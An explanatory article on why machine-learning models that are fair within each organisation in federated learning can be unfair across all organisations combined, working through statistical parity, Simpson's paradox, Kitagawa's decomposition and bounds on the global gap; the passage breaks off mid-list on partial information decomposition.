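# Why models that are fair in each organisation can be unfair when combined

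## Federated learning between organisations and measures of group fairness

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model without sharing their data. Banks, for example, could build a model that decides loan applications by each training a copy on its own customers' data and then combining the copies. *Demystifying Local & Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Hamman and Dutta, 2023) uses this example to illustrate that the shared model may approve men and women at the same rate within every bank, yet approve men far more often than women across all the banks' customers together.

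Papers on federated learning usually call a participating organisation a client. "Silo" means the same thing, and suits a bank or hospital that does not share its records.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard training procedure is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which a Google team introduced for mobile phones: McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. A model in this sense is a long list of numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce a loss, which measures how far the model's predictions lie from the recorded outcomes. A central server coordinates the work and never sees the records. One round runs as follows:

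1. The server sends the current parameters to the silos.
2. Each silo takes a number of training steps on its own records. In each step it computes which small change in the parameters would lower the loss on those records, and makes that change.
3. Each silo sends its new parameters back to the server.
4. The server averages them, weighting each silo by its number of records. With n_k records at silo k and n in total, the new parameters are w = Σ (n_k/n) · w_k.

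The next round starts from the averaged parameters. Suppose a bank with 30,000 records ends the round with one parameter at 0.40, and a bank with 10,000 records has the same parameter at 0.80. The new shared value, weighted by number of records, is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.50.

If every silo takes a single step using all its records, this average is the same step that pooled training (training on everyone's data in one place) would take. Extra local steps reduce communication but break this equivalence, because each silo drifts towards parameters that suit its own records. The average of two good models may not be good. McMahan and colleagues tested this by averaging pairs of small networks that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. When the two networks started from different random parameters, their average predicted badly. When they started from the same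 parameters, their average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. This is encouraging for federated averaging, which starts every round from shared parameters. However, the result covers only prediction loss, and the two sets of images, unlike the customers of two banks, were random samples from one source.

Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026) point out in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* that averaging often favours a large silo in two ways. The server gives it more weight, and it takes more local steps per round because it has more batches of data.

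### Why organisations differ from phones, and why they do not pool their data

Federated learning between organisations is called cross-silo, and federated learning between phones or other devices is called cross-device. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives the typical scale as 2 to 100 participants for cross-silo learning and up to ten billion for cross-device. Only a fraction of phones are available at any moment, 5% or more of those in a round may drop out, and a given phone will probably take part only once. An organisation such as a hospital is almost always available and can keep information from one round to the next.

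A phone mostly holds one person's data, so it has no groups to compare for fairness. A bank has thousands of customers of both sexes and can measure the gap between them itself, so correcting the model separately in each organisation seems natural.

Confidentiality and law are the usual obstacles to putting all the data in one place, according to Avent and colleagues, and they can apply even inside one company with offices in several regions. Participants may also be competitors. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who work on federated learning between organisations, mostly in healthcare and finance. They name the European data protection regulation GDPR and the American health privacy law HIPAA as reasons for interest in it. They found that adoption remains limited, and that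 the barriers include trust, incentives and unclear legal requirements. Most of the fairness research therefore concerns a technology that organisations are only beginning to use.

AEPD and EDPS (2025), the Spanish data protection agency and the European Data Protection Supervisor, warn that model updates can leak personal information and that nobody should assume they are anonymous. They add that, because the data are kept apart, no one can check the quality of the training data as a whole. For the same reason, the server cannot check fairness between men and women across all the banks unless the banks agree to report some statistics by sex. Several of the remedies start with this reporting.

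### Four measures of group fairness

Group fairness means that a model treats demographic groups alike by some statistical standard. Researchers have proposed dozens of standards, and four recur in this field. In their definitions, A is the sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, that defines the groups. Y is the true outcome, and Ŷ is the model's decision. For a loan model, Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay, and Ŷ = 1 means that the model approves the loan. P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) is the share of group a that the model approves.

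Take a bank with 100 male and 100 female applicants:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Approvals among those who would repay | 54 | 30 |
| Approvals among those who would not | 8 | 12 |
| All approvals | 62 | 42 |

Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, requires equal approval rates:

P(Ŷ=1 | A=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=1)

The model approves 62% of the men and 42% of the women, so the statistical parity gap is 20 percentage points.

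Equal opportunity makes the same comparison among qualified people only:

P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=1)

Among applicants who would repay, the model approves 90% of the men (54 of 60) and 75% of the women (30 of 40), so the equal opportunity gap is 15 percentage points.

Equalized odds requires that equality for the unqualified as well:

P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=1), for both y = 0 and y = 1

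Among applicants who would not repay, the model approves 20% of each sex (8 of 40 and 12 of 60). It still fails equalized odds because, among applicants who would repay, the approval rates for the two sexes differ by 15 percentage points.

Calibration by group concerns the score R behind a decision, meaning the probability of repayment that the model assigns before anyone applies a cut-off:

P(Y=1 | R=r, A=a) = r, for every score r and group a

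If 70% of the men with a score of 0.7 repay but only 60% of the women with that score do, the score is too high for those women and calibration fails. *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of calibration for decisions, which compares P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1, A=a) between groups. In the table, 87% of the approved men (54 of 62) and 71% of the approved women (30 of 42) would repay.

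People disagree about which of these measures best captures fairness. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity, and argued that statistical parity is seriously flawed. A bank could satisfy statistical parity by approving qualified men and carelessly chosen women at the same rate. Statistical parity also rules out a perfect predictor, one that approves exactly the people who would repay, when men and women repay at different rates. Equalized odds and equal opportunity always allow that predictor.

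However, Y may be a poor measure of merit. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that recorded outcomes often reflect existing injustice, in which case equal error rates against those outcomes do no good. Statistical parity is also more closely linked to law. Some scholars connect it with the "80 percent rule" in American discussions of disparate impact, under which one group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the other's. In the table, the ratio is 68%.

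A model cannot always meet several fairness standards at once. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that, except in special cases, a score calibrated in each group cannot have both the same average for qualified members of each group and the same average for unqualified members. The result is narrower than readers often assume. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that calibration applies to scores and equalized odds usually to decisions, and that the two are compatible. A bank can keep a calibrated score and still equalise error rates by setting a different cut-off for each group, with some randomisation if necessary.

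### The same model has different gaps on different people

Each of these gaps depends on the joint distribution of A, Y and Ŷ, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan stress, and therefore on the people to whom the bank applies the model, not only on the model itself.

A formula in Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, makes this easy to see. Let π be the share of a group that would repay. The group's approval rate is

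π × (approval rate among repayers) + (1 − π) × (approval rate among non-repayers)

Suppose a model approves 80% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers, for men and women alike, at two banks. At the first bank, half the men and half the women would repay, so the model approves 50% of each group and the statistical parity gap is zero. At the second, 70% of the men but only 40% of the women would repay. The same model approves 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62% of the men and 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44% of the women, a gap of 18 percentage points. Equalized odds holds at both banks. Asiaee and Aryan prove that equalized odds carries over from one population to another whenever the populations differ only in how often each group has the favourable outcome, with the features of repayers and of non-repayers in each group staying the same.

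Real data can vary just as much. *Retiring Adult* (Ding et al., 2021) used American census records to train income-prediction models, each on a single state. Each model's cut-offs were adjusted to meet statistical parity by race in that state, and the model was then tested on the other 49. The parity gap varied substantially from state to state, so a model that met parity in its own state could fail it in another. By contrast, the gap for a model trained on national data from 2014 stayed almost constant through 2018, even as accuracy fell. The variation between places is the greater concern for federated learning, because silos often serve different places.

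A claim that a model is fair is incomplete unless it specifies a population. A model is locally fair if the gap between groups is small on one silo's population, and globally fair if the gap is small on all the silos' populations combined.

### Client fairness is a different goal

Much of the federated learning literature uses the word "fairness" to mean something other than group fairness. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) lists seven notions, including group fairness, fair rewards for participants and fair waiting times for payment. Client fairness is the notion most likely to be confused with group fairness. Hamman and Dutta use the term to mean that the model performs equally well for every client.

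A model has client fairness if it performs similarly across organisations, and group fairness if it treats groups of people similarly. It can have either without the other. A loan model might be 85% accurate at every bank but approve men twice as often as women at each one. Another might approve men and women at the same rate at every bank but be accurate only at the big ones.

Equal performance can be a poor goal even between organisations, because some have noisier data than others. Suppose the lowest loss any model could reach is 0.2 at one bank and 0.5 at another, whose records are noisier. Equal losses then mean a loss of at least 0.5 at both, so the first bank has to accept a worse model than it could have had. Erraji and colleagues propose instead to equalise the gap between each organisation's loss and the lowest loss it could reach, so losses of 0.25 and 0.55 would count as fair.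 Their measure does not take sex or race into account.

### How silos can differ

If every silo's records were a random sample of the same population, local and global fairness would match apart from sampling noise. In practice, silos differ in several ways, which Avent and colleagues classify by which part of the data distribution changes.

The features X may differ between organisations. One bank's customers may be older and better paid than another's, even though a given age and income imply the same chance of repayment at both. A single shared model can in principle serve both banks well. Outcome rates may also differ, with 95% of borrowers repaying at one bank and 80% at another, and they may differ by group within a bank, as in the example with the 18-point gap. The relation between features and outcome, P(Y | X), may differ too. People with the same income and debts may repay in a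 town with steady work but default in a town whose main employer has just closed. One model cannot then be right for both banks, and Avent and colleagues suggest that some tailoring to each silo may be essential. Silos also hold very different amounts of data. Real federated datasets probably combine all these differences, but when Avent and colleagues wrote, most experiments imitated only differences in outcome rates, by splitting an existing dataset according to its outcome labels.

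That list has no separate entry for group shares, the proportions of each demographic group at a silo. Differences in group shares count as differences in features if the sensitive attribute is one of the model's inputs, but they need separate treatment when assessing fairness. Hamman and Dutta give the example of two lenders, one whose customers are 90% women and another whose customers are 90% men. If the second lender approves both sexes at a higher rate than the first, men have a higher approval rate overall, although neither lender treats its own men and women differently.

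## Local and global fairness of a single model

A bank can check whether a shared loan model is fair by comparing how many of its own male and female applicants the model approves. The same comparison over all the banks' applicants may give a different answer, although the model has not changed. A fixed model can look fair on one population and unfair on another, however it was trained.

### The local gap and the global gap

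Let S be the silo to which a person belongs. For a fixed model, the approval rate of group a at silo k is

r_k(a) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=a, S=k)

and the group's approval rate across all silos is

R(a) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=a)

With A = 1 for men and A = 0 for women, the local gap at silo k is r_k(1) − r_k(0) and the global gap is R(1) − R(0). A positive gap favours men. Papers usually report only the size of a gap, but the sign matters because gaps in opposite directions can cancel.

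A model is globally fair if the gap across all silos combined is close to zero, and locally fair if the gap is close to zero at every silo. How close it must be is a matter of choice. *FedFACT* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sets one tolerance for the global gap and a separate one for each silo, so one bank could allow a gap of 2 percentage points and another a gap of 5. When there are more than two groups, the paper compares each group's rate with the rate for everyone in the population concerned.

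These gaps measure statistical parity. Adding Y=1 to the condition in each rate gives the equal opportunity versions.

Each person counts once in the global population, so a bank with ten times as many applicants has ten times the weight. A silo has a local gap only if it contains members of both groups. A bank whose customers are all women therefore has no local gap, but its decisions still affect the global gap.

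Some federated schemes give each silo its own adapted version of the model. *Achieving Fairness Across Local and Global Models in Federated Learning* (Makhija, Han and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines local fairness by the model that a silo deploys. If all silos use the same model, as in the examples that follow, any difference between the local and global gaps comes from who the people are and which silos they are in.

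### Two fair departments and an unfair total

In Wang and colleagues' example, the silos are a college's two departments instead of the banks, and the favourable decision is acceptance.

| | Women applying | Women accepted | Men applying | Men accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 90 | 18 (20%) | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| Department B | 10 | 8 (80%) | 90 | 72 (80%) |
| College | 100 | 26 (26%) | 100 | 74 (74%) |

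Department A accepts 20% of each sex and Department B accepts 80% of each sex, so both local gaps are zero. The college as a whole accepts 26% of the women and 74% of the men, a global gap of 48 percentage points. Neither department could find this gap in its own figures.

This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population disappears or reverses in every part of it. The paradox is named after Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in a 1951 paper, though Karl Pearson and George Udny Yule had described the effect about half a century earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) distinguishes several varieties. The college example is Yule's association paradox, in which the association is zero in every part and appears only in the whole population.

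The best-known real example is graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. In the six largest departments combined, the rates were 45% for men and 30% for women. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) recalculates these two rates as if men and women had applied to each of the six departments in the same proportions. The men's rate falls to 39% and the women's rises to 43%.

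### Each group has its own weights

The reason lies in how a group's overall rate builds up from its rates in the silos:

P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) = Σ_k P(S=k | A=a) × P(Ŷ=1 | A=a, S=k)

The overall rate is an average of the silo rates, and the weight on silo k is the fraction of the group's members who are there. At the college, 90% of the women apply to Department A and 90% of the men to Department B:

Women: 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.26

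Men: 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.74

Both lines average the same two acceptance rates, 20% and 80%. Only the weights differ.

A group's weight in a silo is the fraction of the group's people who are in that silo, P(S=k | A=a), whereas its group share is the fraction of the silo's people who belong to the group, P(A=a | S=k). If every silo has the same group shares, men and women are spread over the silos in the same way and have the same weights. The global gap is then the average of the local gaps, weighted by silo size, so it must be zero if every local gap is zero.

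When all the local gaps are zero, uneven weights alone do not create a global gap. If both departments accepted 50% of men and 50% of women, the college would too, however the applicants were split between departments. The 48-point gap requires both that men and women apply to the departments in different proportions and that the departments accept at different rates.

### Splitting the gap into two parts

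Demographers met the same problem when they compared death rates. One town may have a higher death rate than another because people of a given age die more often there, or because more of its people are old. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split such a difference into a part due to the death rates at each age and a part due to the population's age composition. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) sets out the formula and compares it with a method economists use for wage gaps.

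Write p_k(a) for the weight P(S=k | A=a). The global gap is the sum of

within-silo part = Σ_k ½[p_k(1) + p_k(0)] × [r_k(1) − r_k(0)]

between-silo part = Σ_k ½[r_k(1) + r_k(0)] × [p_k(1) − p_k(0)]

The within-silo part is a weighted average of the local gaps, where each silo's weight is the average of the share of men and the share of women who are in it. The between-silo part is the sum, over all silos, of the difference between those two shares times the average of the silo's approval rates for men and women. For one silo, the two parts add up to p_k(1)r_k(1) − p_k(0)r_k(0), which is that silo's contribution to R(1) − R(0), so over all silos they add up to exactly R(1) − R(0).

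For the college, the within-silo part is zero because both local gaps are zero. The between-silo part is

0.20 × (0.1 − 0.9) + 0.80 × (0.9 − 0.1) = −0.16 + 0.64 = 0.48

so the whole gap lies between the departments. With two silos there is a quicker way to get the number. The men's weight on Department B is 0.8 higher than the women's, and Department B's acceptance rate is 0.6 higher than Department A's. The product is 0.48. Halving either difference would halve the gap.

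The formula needs only rates and weights. Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that a researcher could therefore apply it where confidentiality rules out access to individual records. Banks in a federation face the same restriction. Each bank would have to report how many men and how many women applied, and how many of each the model approved.

The split depends partly on convention. Kitagawa also published a version with a third term for the interaction between rates and composition, and an analyst can use one group's rates as the standard instead of the average. When local gaps differ a lot between silos, these choices move some of the total from one part to the other. They make no difference at the college, where men and women have identical rates in each department. The split also can't be used to decide whether the choice of department excuses the gap.

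### Fair overall and unfair in every silo

A model can also be fair globally but unfair locally. Hamman and Dutta describe two lenders with the same mix of men and women, where the model approves only the men at one and only the women at the other. If each lender has 100 men and 100 women, the model approves 100 of the 200 men and 100 of the 200 women. The global gap is zero, while the local gaps are +100 and −100 percentage points.

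A single model could do this without knowing which lender an applicant has come to. A rule that approves everyone with a permanent job would produce this pattern if all the men and none of the women at the first lender had permanent jobs, and the opposite held at the second. Makhija and colleagues give a less extreme case, in which a model for planning treatment favours younger patients at one hospital and older patients at another.

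Both parts of Kitagawa's formula are zero for the two lenders. The between-silo part is zero because men and women have the same weights, and the within-silo part is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. The within-silo part is an average of signed gaps, so it can be zero even when each lender is unfair. Establishing local fairness requires checking each gap separately.

This cancellation is not Simpson's paradox, which requires the association to have the same direction, or to be absent, in all the parts. But Simpson's paradox can also hide local unfairness, and arguably in a more worrying way, since every silo may be unfair to the same group. Take two banks that both approve women less often than men:

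| | Men applying | Men approved | Women applying | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 400 | 200 (50%) | 300 | 135 (45%) |
| Bank 2 | 300 | 255 (85%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| Both | 700 | 455 (65%) | 700 | 455 (65%) |

Women are 5 points behind men at each bank and level with them overall. The within-silo part is +5 points, and the between-silo part is −5 because a larger share of women than of men apply to the bank that approves more people. A regulator who saw only the bottom row would find parity. In Simpson's own example, a medical treatment likewise appeared to help both men and women but made no difference in the two combined.

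If the customers were more divided by sex between the banks, the global gap would reverse. With the same approval rates but 90% of the men at Bank 1 and 90% of the women at Bank 2, the banks together would approve 53.5% of the men and 76.5% of the women. Women would then be 23 points ahead overall but still 5 points behind at each bank.

Whatever the weights, a group's overall rate lies between its lowest and highest rates in any silo. If the lowest rate for men at any bank were above the highest rate for women at any bank, men would have the higher overall rate however customers were distributed among the banks. In the example the ranges overlap, since women at Bank 2 have a higher rate than men at Bank 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whenever the ranges overlap in this way, some distribution of people over the silos will remove or reverse the gap.

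### What Wang and colleagues prove

Wang and colleagues turn these examples into a general result. It covers statistical parity, equal opportunity and their version of calibration, along with any other measure that compares a ratio for one group with the corresponding ratio for the other. Their theorem has two halves, and in both of them C is any number from 0 to 1:

- Some model and some set of silos exist for which every local gap is zero and the global gap is at least C.
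- Some model and some set of silos exist for which the global gap is zero and every local gap is at least C.

The proof of the first half uses an extreme version of the college example. The model approves everybody at one silo and nobody at the others, so every local gap is zero. Nearly everyone at the first silo belongs to one group, and nearly everyone elsewhere belongs to the other. Suppose the first bank has 990 men and 10 women and approves them all, while the second has 10 men and 990 women and rejects them all. The model approves 99% of the men and 1% of the women, a gap of 98 points. More lopsided banks can bring the gap arbitrarily close to 100 points, but the gap can't reach 100, because each bank would then have customers of only one sex and no local gap to measure.

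For the second half, the model favours one group by C at half of the silos and the other group by C at the rest, and the two sets balance.

In general, the global gap cannot be calculated as a weighted average of the local gaps, even if the weights reflect the size of each silo. At the college, both local gaps are zero, so any weighted average of them is also zero, but the global gap is 48 points. Keeping the signs of the local gaps does not help, because both gaps are still zero.

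If each bank sends the server only its local gap, the server cannot determine whether the global gap is zero or 48 points. The four counts from each bank would be enough to calculate it.

### From possible distributions to ordinary data

The theorem proves that certain distributions exist, which is enough to show that neither local nor global fairness guarantees the other without a further assumption about the silos. It does not show how often the two differ in practice, or by how much. The distributions in the proof are very unlike ordinary banking, with almost complete segregation by sex and a model that approves all of one bank's customers and none of the other's. A single shared model could do this only if some feature, such as income or address, separated the two banks' customers almost perfectly.

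According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in 2009 suggest that an association reverses in at most about 3% of randomly drawn tables of numbers. This offers little reassurance about fairness, because a random table is a poor model of a bank or a hospital. A model can also be unfair overall without a reversal. If every bank has a 2-point gap in favour of men and the total has a 12-point gap in the same direction, a model that every bank would pass still fails overall. Local gaps of exactly zero would also be very unlikely in random data, but locally fair training is designed to produce them.

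Hospital records give a better idea of how unevenly real institutions serve different groups. In 2019, 12% of hospitals accounted for half of all hospitalisations of Black patients on Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for people over 65, according to *Upstream Factors Associated With Hospitalization in Black- and Minority-Serving Hospitals*. This figure somewhat overstates the difference in weights, because large hospitals treat more patients of every race. But the racial mix of patients also varies widely. *Patient and Hospital Factors Associated With Differences in Mortality Rates* (Asch, Islam and colleagues, 2021) covers 44,217 Black and White Medicare patients with COVID-19 at 1,188 hospitals. More than half of the patients studied were Black in the fifth of hospitals with the highest share of Black patients, compared with fewer than one in ten in the lowest fifth.

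Asch and colleagues counted deaths and discharges to hospice care within 30 days. A fairness audit would count a model's decisions instead of these outcomes, but the arithmetic is the same. The rate was 13.48% for Black patients and 12.86% for White patients. They then simulated sending the Black patients, with their own ages and illnesses, to the same hospitals as the White patients in the same proportions. In the simulation, the rate for Black patients fell to 12.23%.

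Those three figures give a version of Kitagawa's split, with the White patients' weights as the standard. The between-hospital part is 13.48 − 12.23 = 1.25 points, and the within-hospital part is 12.23 − 12.86 = −0.63. The two parts partly cancel, leaving an overall gap of 0.62 points. Black patients were younger on average, which may explain some of the negative within-hospital part. After adjusting for age, illness, income and date of admission, Asch and colleagues found that Black patients had 11% higher odds of dying or entering a hospice. When they also compared patients only with others at the same hospital, the difference shrank to 2%, too small to distinguish from chance.

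They were less sure that hospitals were the right unit, because comparing patients within the same state, regardless of hospital, also made the difference statistically insignificant. In a federation, too, a gap between silos may be a gap between the regions they serve, and the formula cannot separate the two because its silos are fixed in advance.

A smaller study is closer to the college example. *Determinants of hospital outcomes for patients with COVID-19* followed patients at the University of Pennsylvania health system's hospitals. Black patients appeared to have a lower risk of death than White patients across the system, but the risk did not differ systematically by race within individual hospitals. Black patients had gone more often to the urban Philadelphia hospitals, where the risk of death was lower for everyone.

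The pattern is different for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. *Association of Racial and Socioeconomic Disparities With Outcomes* reports differences between Black and White patients within hospitals but no meaningful difference between hospitals. Black patients were not concentrated in worse-performing hospitals, and a hospital that did better than expected for one race usually did so for the other. In data like these, local figures would show most of what the global figure does. However, the analysis could include only hospitals that treated enough patients of both races. Even with the threshold lowered to ten patients in each group, it would have covered at most 40% of American hospitals. The excluded hospitals include the most segregated ones, where Black and White patients' weights differ most.

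## How group shares limit the gap between local and global fairness

A model with no gap at any silo can still have a global gap, but the group shares limit how large it can be. If banks know how many men and how many women each serves, they can work out before training a model the largest global gap that locally fair decisions could produce.

### The largest gap when every silo is fair

When no silo has a local gap, men and women at silo k have the same approval rate, r_k, and only the between-silo part of Kitagawa's split remains. The global gap is then

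Σ_k r_k × [p_k(1) − p_k(0)]

where p_k(1) and p_k(0) are again the fractions of all men and of all women who are at silo k. Each group's fractions add up to 1, so the differences in brackets add up to zero. Wherever some silos have more than their share of the men, others have correspondingly less. The total surplus is

D = ½ Σ_k |p_k(1) − p_k(0)|

D is the distance between the two groups' distributions over the silos. It equals the fraction of men who would have to change silos for men to be distributed as women are. Moving a man from one silo to another changes his chance of approval by at most the difference between the highest and lowest approval rates, so

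global gap ≤ D × (highest r_k − lowest r_k)

At the college, D is 0.8 and the limit is 48 points, the same as the actual gap. The gap always equals the limit when there are two silos, but it is usually smaller when there are more, because the surplus of men is rarely all in the silos with the highest approval rates.

The spread of rates can't exceed 1, so the largest possible gap is D. A model reaches this gap by approving everyone in silos where men are over-represented and nobody elsewhere. Kitagawa's split extends the result to silos with small local gaps. If no local gap exceeds 5 points, the within-silo part is at most 5 points, and the between-silo part is at most D times the spread of the silos' average rates.

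Sociologists use the same distance to measure segregation, calling it the dissimilarity index and normally multiplying it by 100. *Segregated Patterns of Hospital Care Delivery and Health Outcomes* reports an average of 23 for racial segregation between hospitals across 280 regional markets in the United States, with 51 in Detroit and 55 in Washington. Suppose a model has no racial gap inside any hospital, but its rates of favourable decisions differ by up to 20 percentage points between hospitals. The racial gap across the whole market could then be at most 4.6 percentage points in an average market and 11 in Washington.

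Group shares often differ between organisations. *Measuring Local-Area Racial Segregation for Medicare Hospital Admissions* (Akré, Chyn and colleagues, 2024) found that 79.4% of 1,991 hospitals admitted a proportion of Black Medicare patients that was not representative of their market area.

An experiment with skin images divided among five silos fits the formula. Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning*, held local gaps to 5 points and lowered the permitted global gap from 30 points to 5. Accuracy did not fall when women's share was the same in every silo, but it fell by 2.5% when the share ranged from 10% to 90%.

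### Wang and colleagues' heterogeneity coefficient

Wang and colleagues measure unevenness differently. Their heterogeneity coefficient, β, compares the ratio of women to men at each silo with the ratio across all silos, and takes the largest relative difference:

β = max_k | (ratio at silo k) / (overall ratio) − 1 |

The fraction inside equals p_k(0)/p_k(1), so β measures how far women's weight on a silo can differ from men's, as a proportion of men's. They prove that if no local gap exceeds ε, the global gap is at most ε + β.

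At each silo, the women's approval rate is within ε of the men's. The proof averages the men's rates using the women's weights instead of the men's, which changes the result by at most β times the men's overall approval rate. The last step rounds that overall rate up to 100%. Without the rounding, the proof gives a slightly stronger bound, ε + β × (men's overall approval rate).

For example, two silos of equal size might be 55% and 45% women. The overall ratio of women to men is 1 and the first silo's ratio is 55/45, so β is 0.22. The first silo has 55% of all the women and 45% of all the men, so D is 0.10. If both local gaps are zero, the theorem's limit on the global gap is 22 percentage points, but the largest possible gap is 10.

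| Silos | D, the largest possible gap | β |
|---|---|---|
| Equal size, 55% and 45% women | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 900 people (490 women) and 100 people (10 women) | 0.16 | 0.89, or 8 with the sexes swapped |
| The college | 0.80 | 8 |

For the college, the theorem limits the gap to 800 percentage points, which is uninformative because no gap can exceed 100. The bound is so large because β depends on the relative difference between the two groups' weights, which has no upper limit. At Department A, women's weight is 0.9, nine times men's weight of 0.1. Once any silo's weight for women is twice its weight for men, β reaches 1 and the bound ε + β is useless.

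A further weakness, shown in the middle row, is that β depends on the most unusual silo, however small, whereas D depends on how many people each silo has. β also changes if men and women are swapped in the ratio. The proof holds in either order, so an analyst may use the smaller value, but even 0.89 is far above the true maximum of 0.16.

For two equal silos, Wang and colleagues' bound is always at least twice the true maximum, although they describe it as tight when the coefficient is small. The bound does shrink to zero along with the true maximum. D is never larger than β, and both can be calculated from the same counts alone, so D is the better check. The theorem is still useful for explaining why locally fair training can work when silos are nearly alike.

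Both limits apply to a single model whose local gap is known at every silo. *AFed* (2025) considers a model trained at one silo, which may behave differently on people from other silos. It bounds that model's global parity gap using the distance between each group's data at that silo and the same group's data overall, so the bound depends on people's features as well as the headcounts.

### Different measures need different shares

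For statistical parity, the shares include everyone in each group. Equal opportunity compares only qualified people, so the weight of silo k for men becomes the fraction of all qualified men who are in silo k, P(S=k | Y=1, A=1).

Two banks can therefore have identical numbers of men and women and still be uneven in the way that matters. Suppose each has 100 male and 100 female applicants, and the model approves the same proportion of repayers of each sex within each bank:

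| | Men who would repay | Women who would repay | Approval rate among repayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 80 | 40 | 90% |
| Bank 2 | 40 | 80 | 60% |

Both local equal opportunity gaps are zero. Bank 1 has two-thirds of the qualified men but only one-third of the qualified women, so D among qualified applicants is one-third. Across both banks, the model approves 80% of qualified men and 70% of qualified women. This global gap of 10 points equals D times the 30-point difference between the two banks' approval rates for qualified applicants. Calculating D from all men and women, qualified or not, would have given zero and predicted no gap.

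Equalized odds requires the same check among people who would not repay. Bank 1 has 20 such men and 60 such women, and Bank 2 has 60 such men and 20 such women, so D is 0.5 for them.

Calibration is calculated over the people the model approves, who aren't known until the model exists. Wang and colleagues therefore restrict their bound to what they call proper measures, whose denominators depend only on the data. These include statistical parity and equal opportunity but not their version of calibration.

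### A fairness result can lapse when a silo joins or grows

The silos' weights may change as organisations join or leave a federation, or grow at different speeds. Wang and colleagues examine when a model would stay globally fair under every possible weighting. Under their theorem, the two groups must have the same rate within each silo, and that rate must be the same in all silos. For example, a model that approves 40% of men and 40% of women at every bank meets this condition for statistical parity.

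This condition is sufficient but, contrary to the theorem, not necessary. Suppose two banks each have equal numbers of men and women, and the model approves 20% of both sexes at one bank and 80% at the other. Each bank's weight is the same for men as for women, however large either bank becomes, so the global gap is always zero. The proof misses this case because it requires every term in a sum over pairs of silos to be zero, although two terms can cancel. The correct condition is that no silo has a local gap and any two silos have either the same approval rate or the same group shares.

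Few federations would meet even the corrected condition. Suppose those two banks each have 100 men and 100 women, and a third bank joins with 20 men and 180 women. The model approves 20% of each sex at the third bank, and all three local gaps are zero. But across the three banks it approves 104 of 220 men (47%) and 136 of 380 women (36%), so the global gap rises from zero to 11.5 points, even though the model and its decisions at the first two banks haven't changed.

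Growth can have the same effect when local gaps cancel. Suppose the lender where the model approves only women doubles in size, from 100 men and 100 women to 200 of each, while the other lender still has 100 of each. The model then approves 100 of 300 men and 200 of 300 women, so global parity becomes a 33-point gap in favour of women. Auditors of global fairness should therefore record which silos are included and how large each one is, and repeat the audit when either changes.

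### Measuring unfairness in bits

The limits so far concern differences between approval rates. Hamman and Dutta use mutual information instead, which measures how much learning one fact reduces uncertainty about another. Here the two facts are a person's sex and the model's decision. If the model approves men and women at the same rate, learning that it approved someone gives no help in guessing the person's sex, and the mutual information is zero. If it approves all men and no women, the decision settles the question. With equal numbers of men and women, the mutual information is then 1 bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The formula is

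I(A;Ŷ) = Σ P(a,ŷ) × log₂ [ P(a,ŷ) / (P(a)P(ŷ)) ]

where the sum covers every combination of group and decision. The fraction compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur if sex and decision were unrelated.

Hamman and Dutta call the mutual information I(A;Ŷ) the global disparity. Their local disparity, I(A;Ŷ|S), is the average of the same quantity calculated within each silo, weighted by silo size. Mutual information is never negative, so opposite local gaps can't cancel, and the average is zero only if every local gap is zero.

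They also prove that I limits the statistical parity gap, which is measured in percentage points. If a fraction q of people belong to one group, the gap is at most √(I/2) / (2q(1−q)), with I in natural units (bits times 0.693). The college's 48-point gap corresponds to 0.17 bits, for which the formula gives a maximum of 49 points.

### Unique, redundant and masked disparity

Partial information decomposition is a way of dividing up the information that two sources provide about a third thing. Dutta and Hamman (2023), in *A Review of Partial Information Decomposition in Algorithmic Fairness and Explainability*, describe other uses of it, such as isolating the part of a disparity that essential job requirements do not account for. In the federated case, the two sources are the model's decision and the person's silo, and both may provide information about the person's sex. Hamman and Dutta distinguish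 three components of disparity:

- **Unique disparity** is information about sex that the decision provides and the silo does not.
- **Redundant disparity** is information that both provide. It is their measure of global unfairness that arises because group membership and decisions both vary with the silo.
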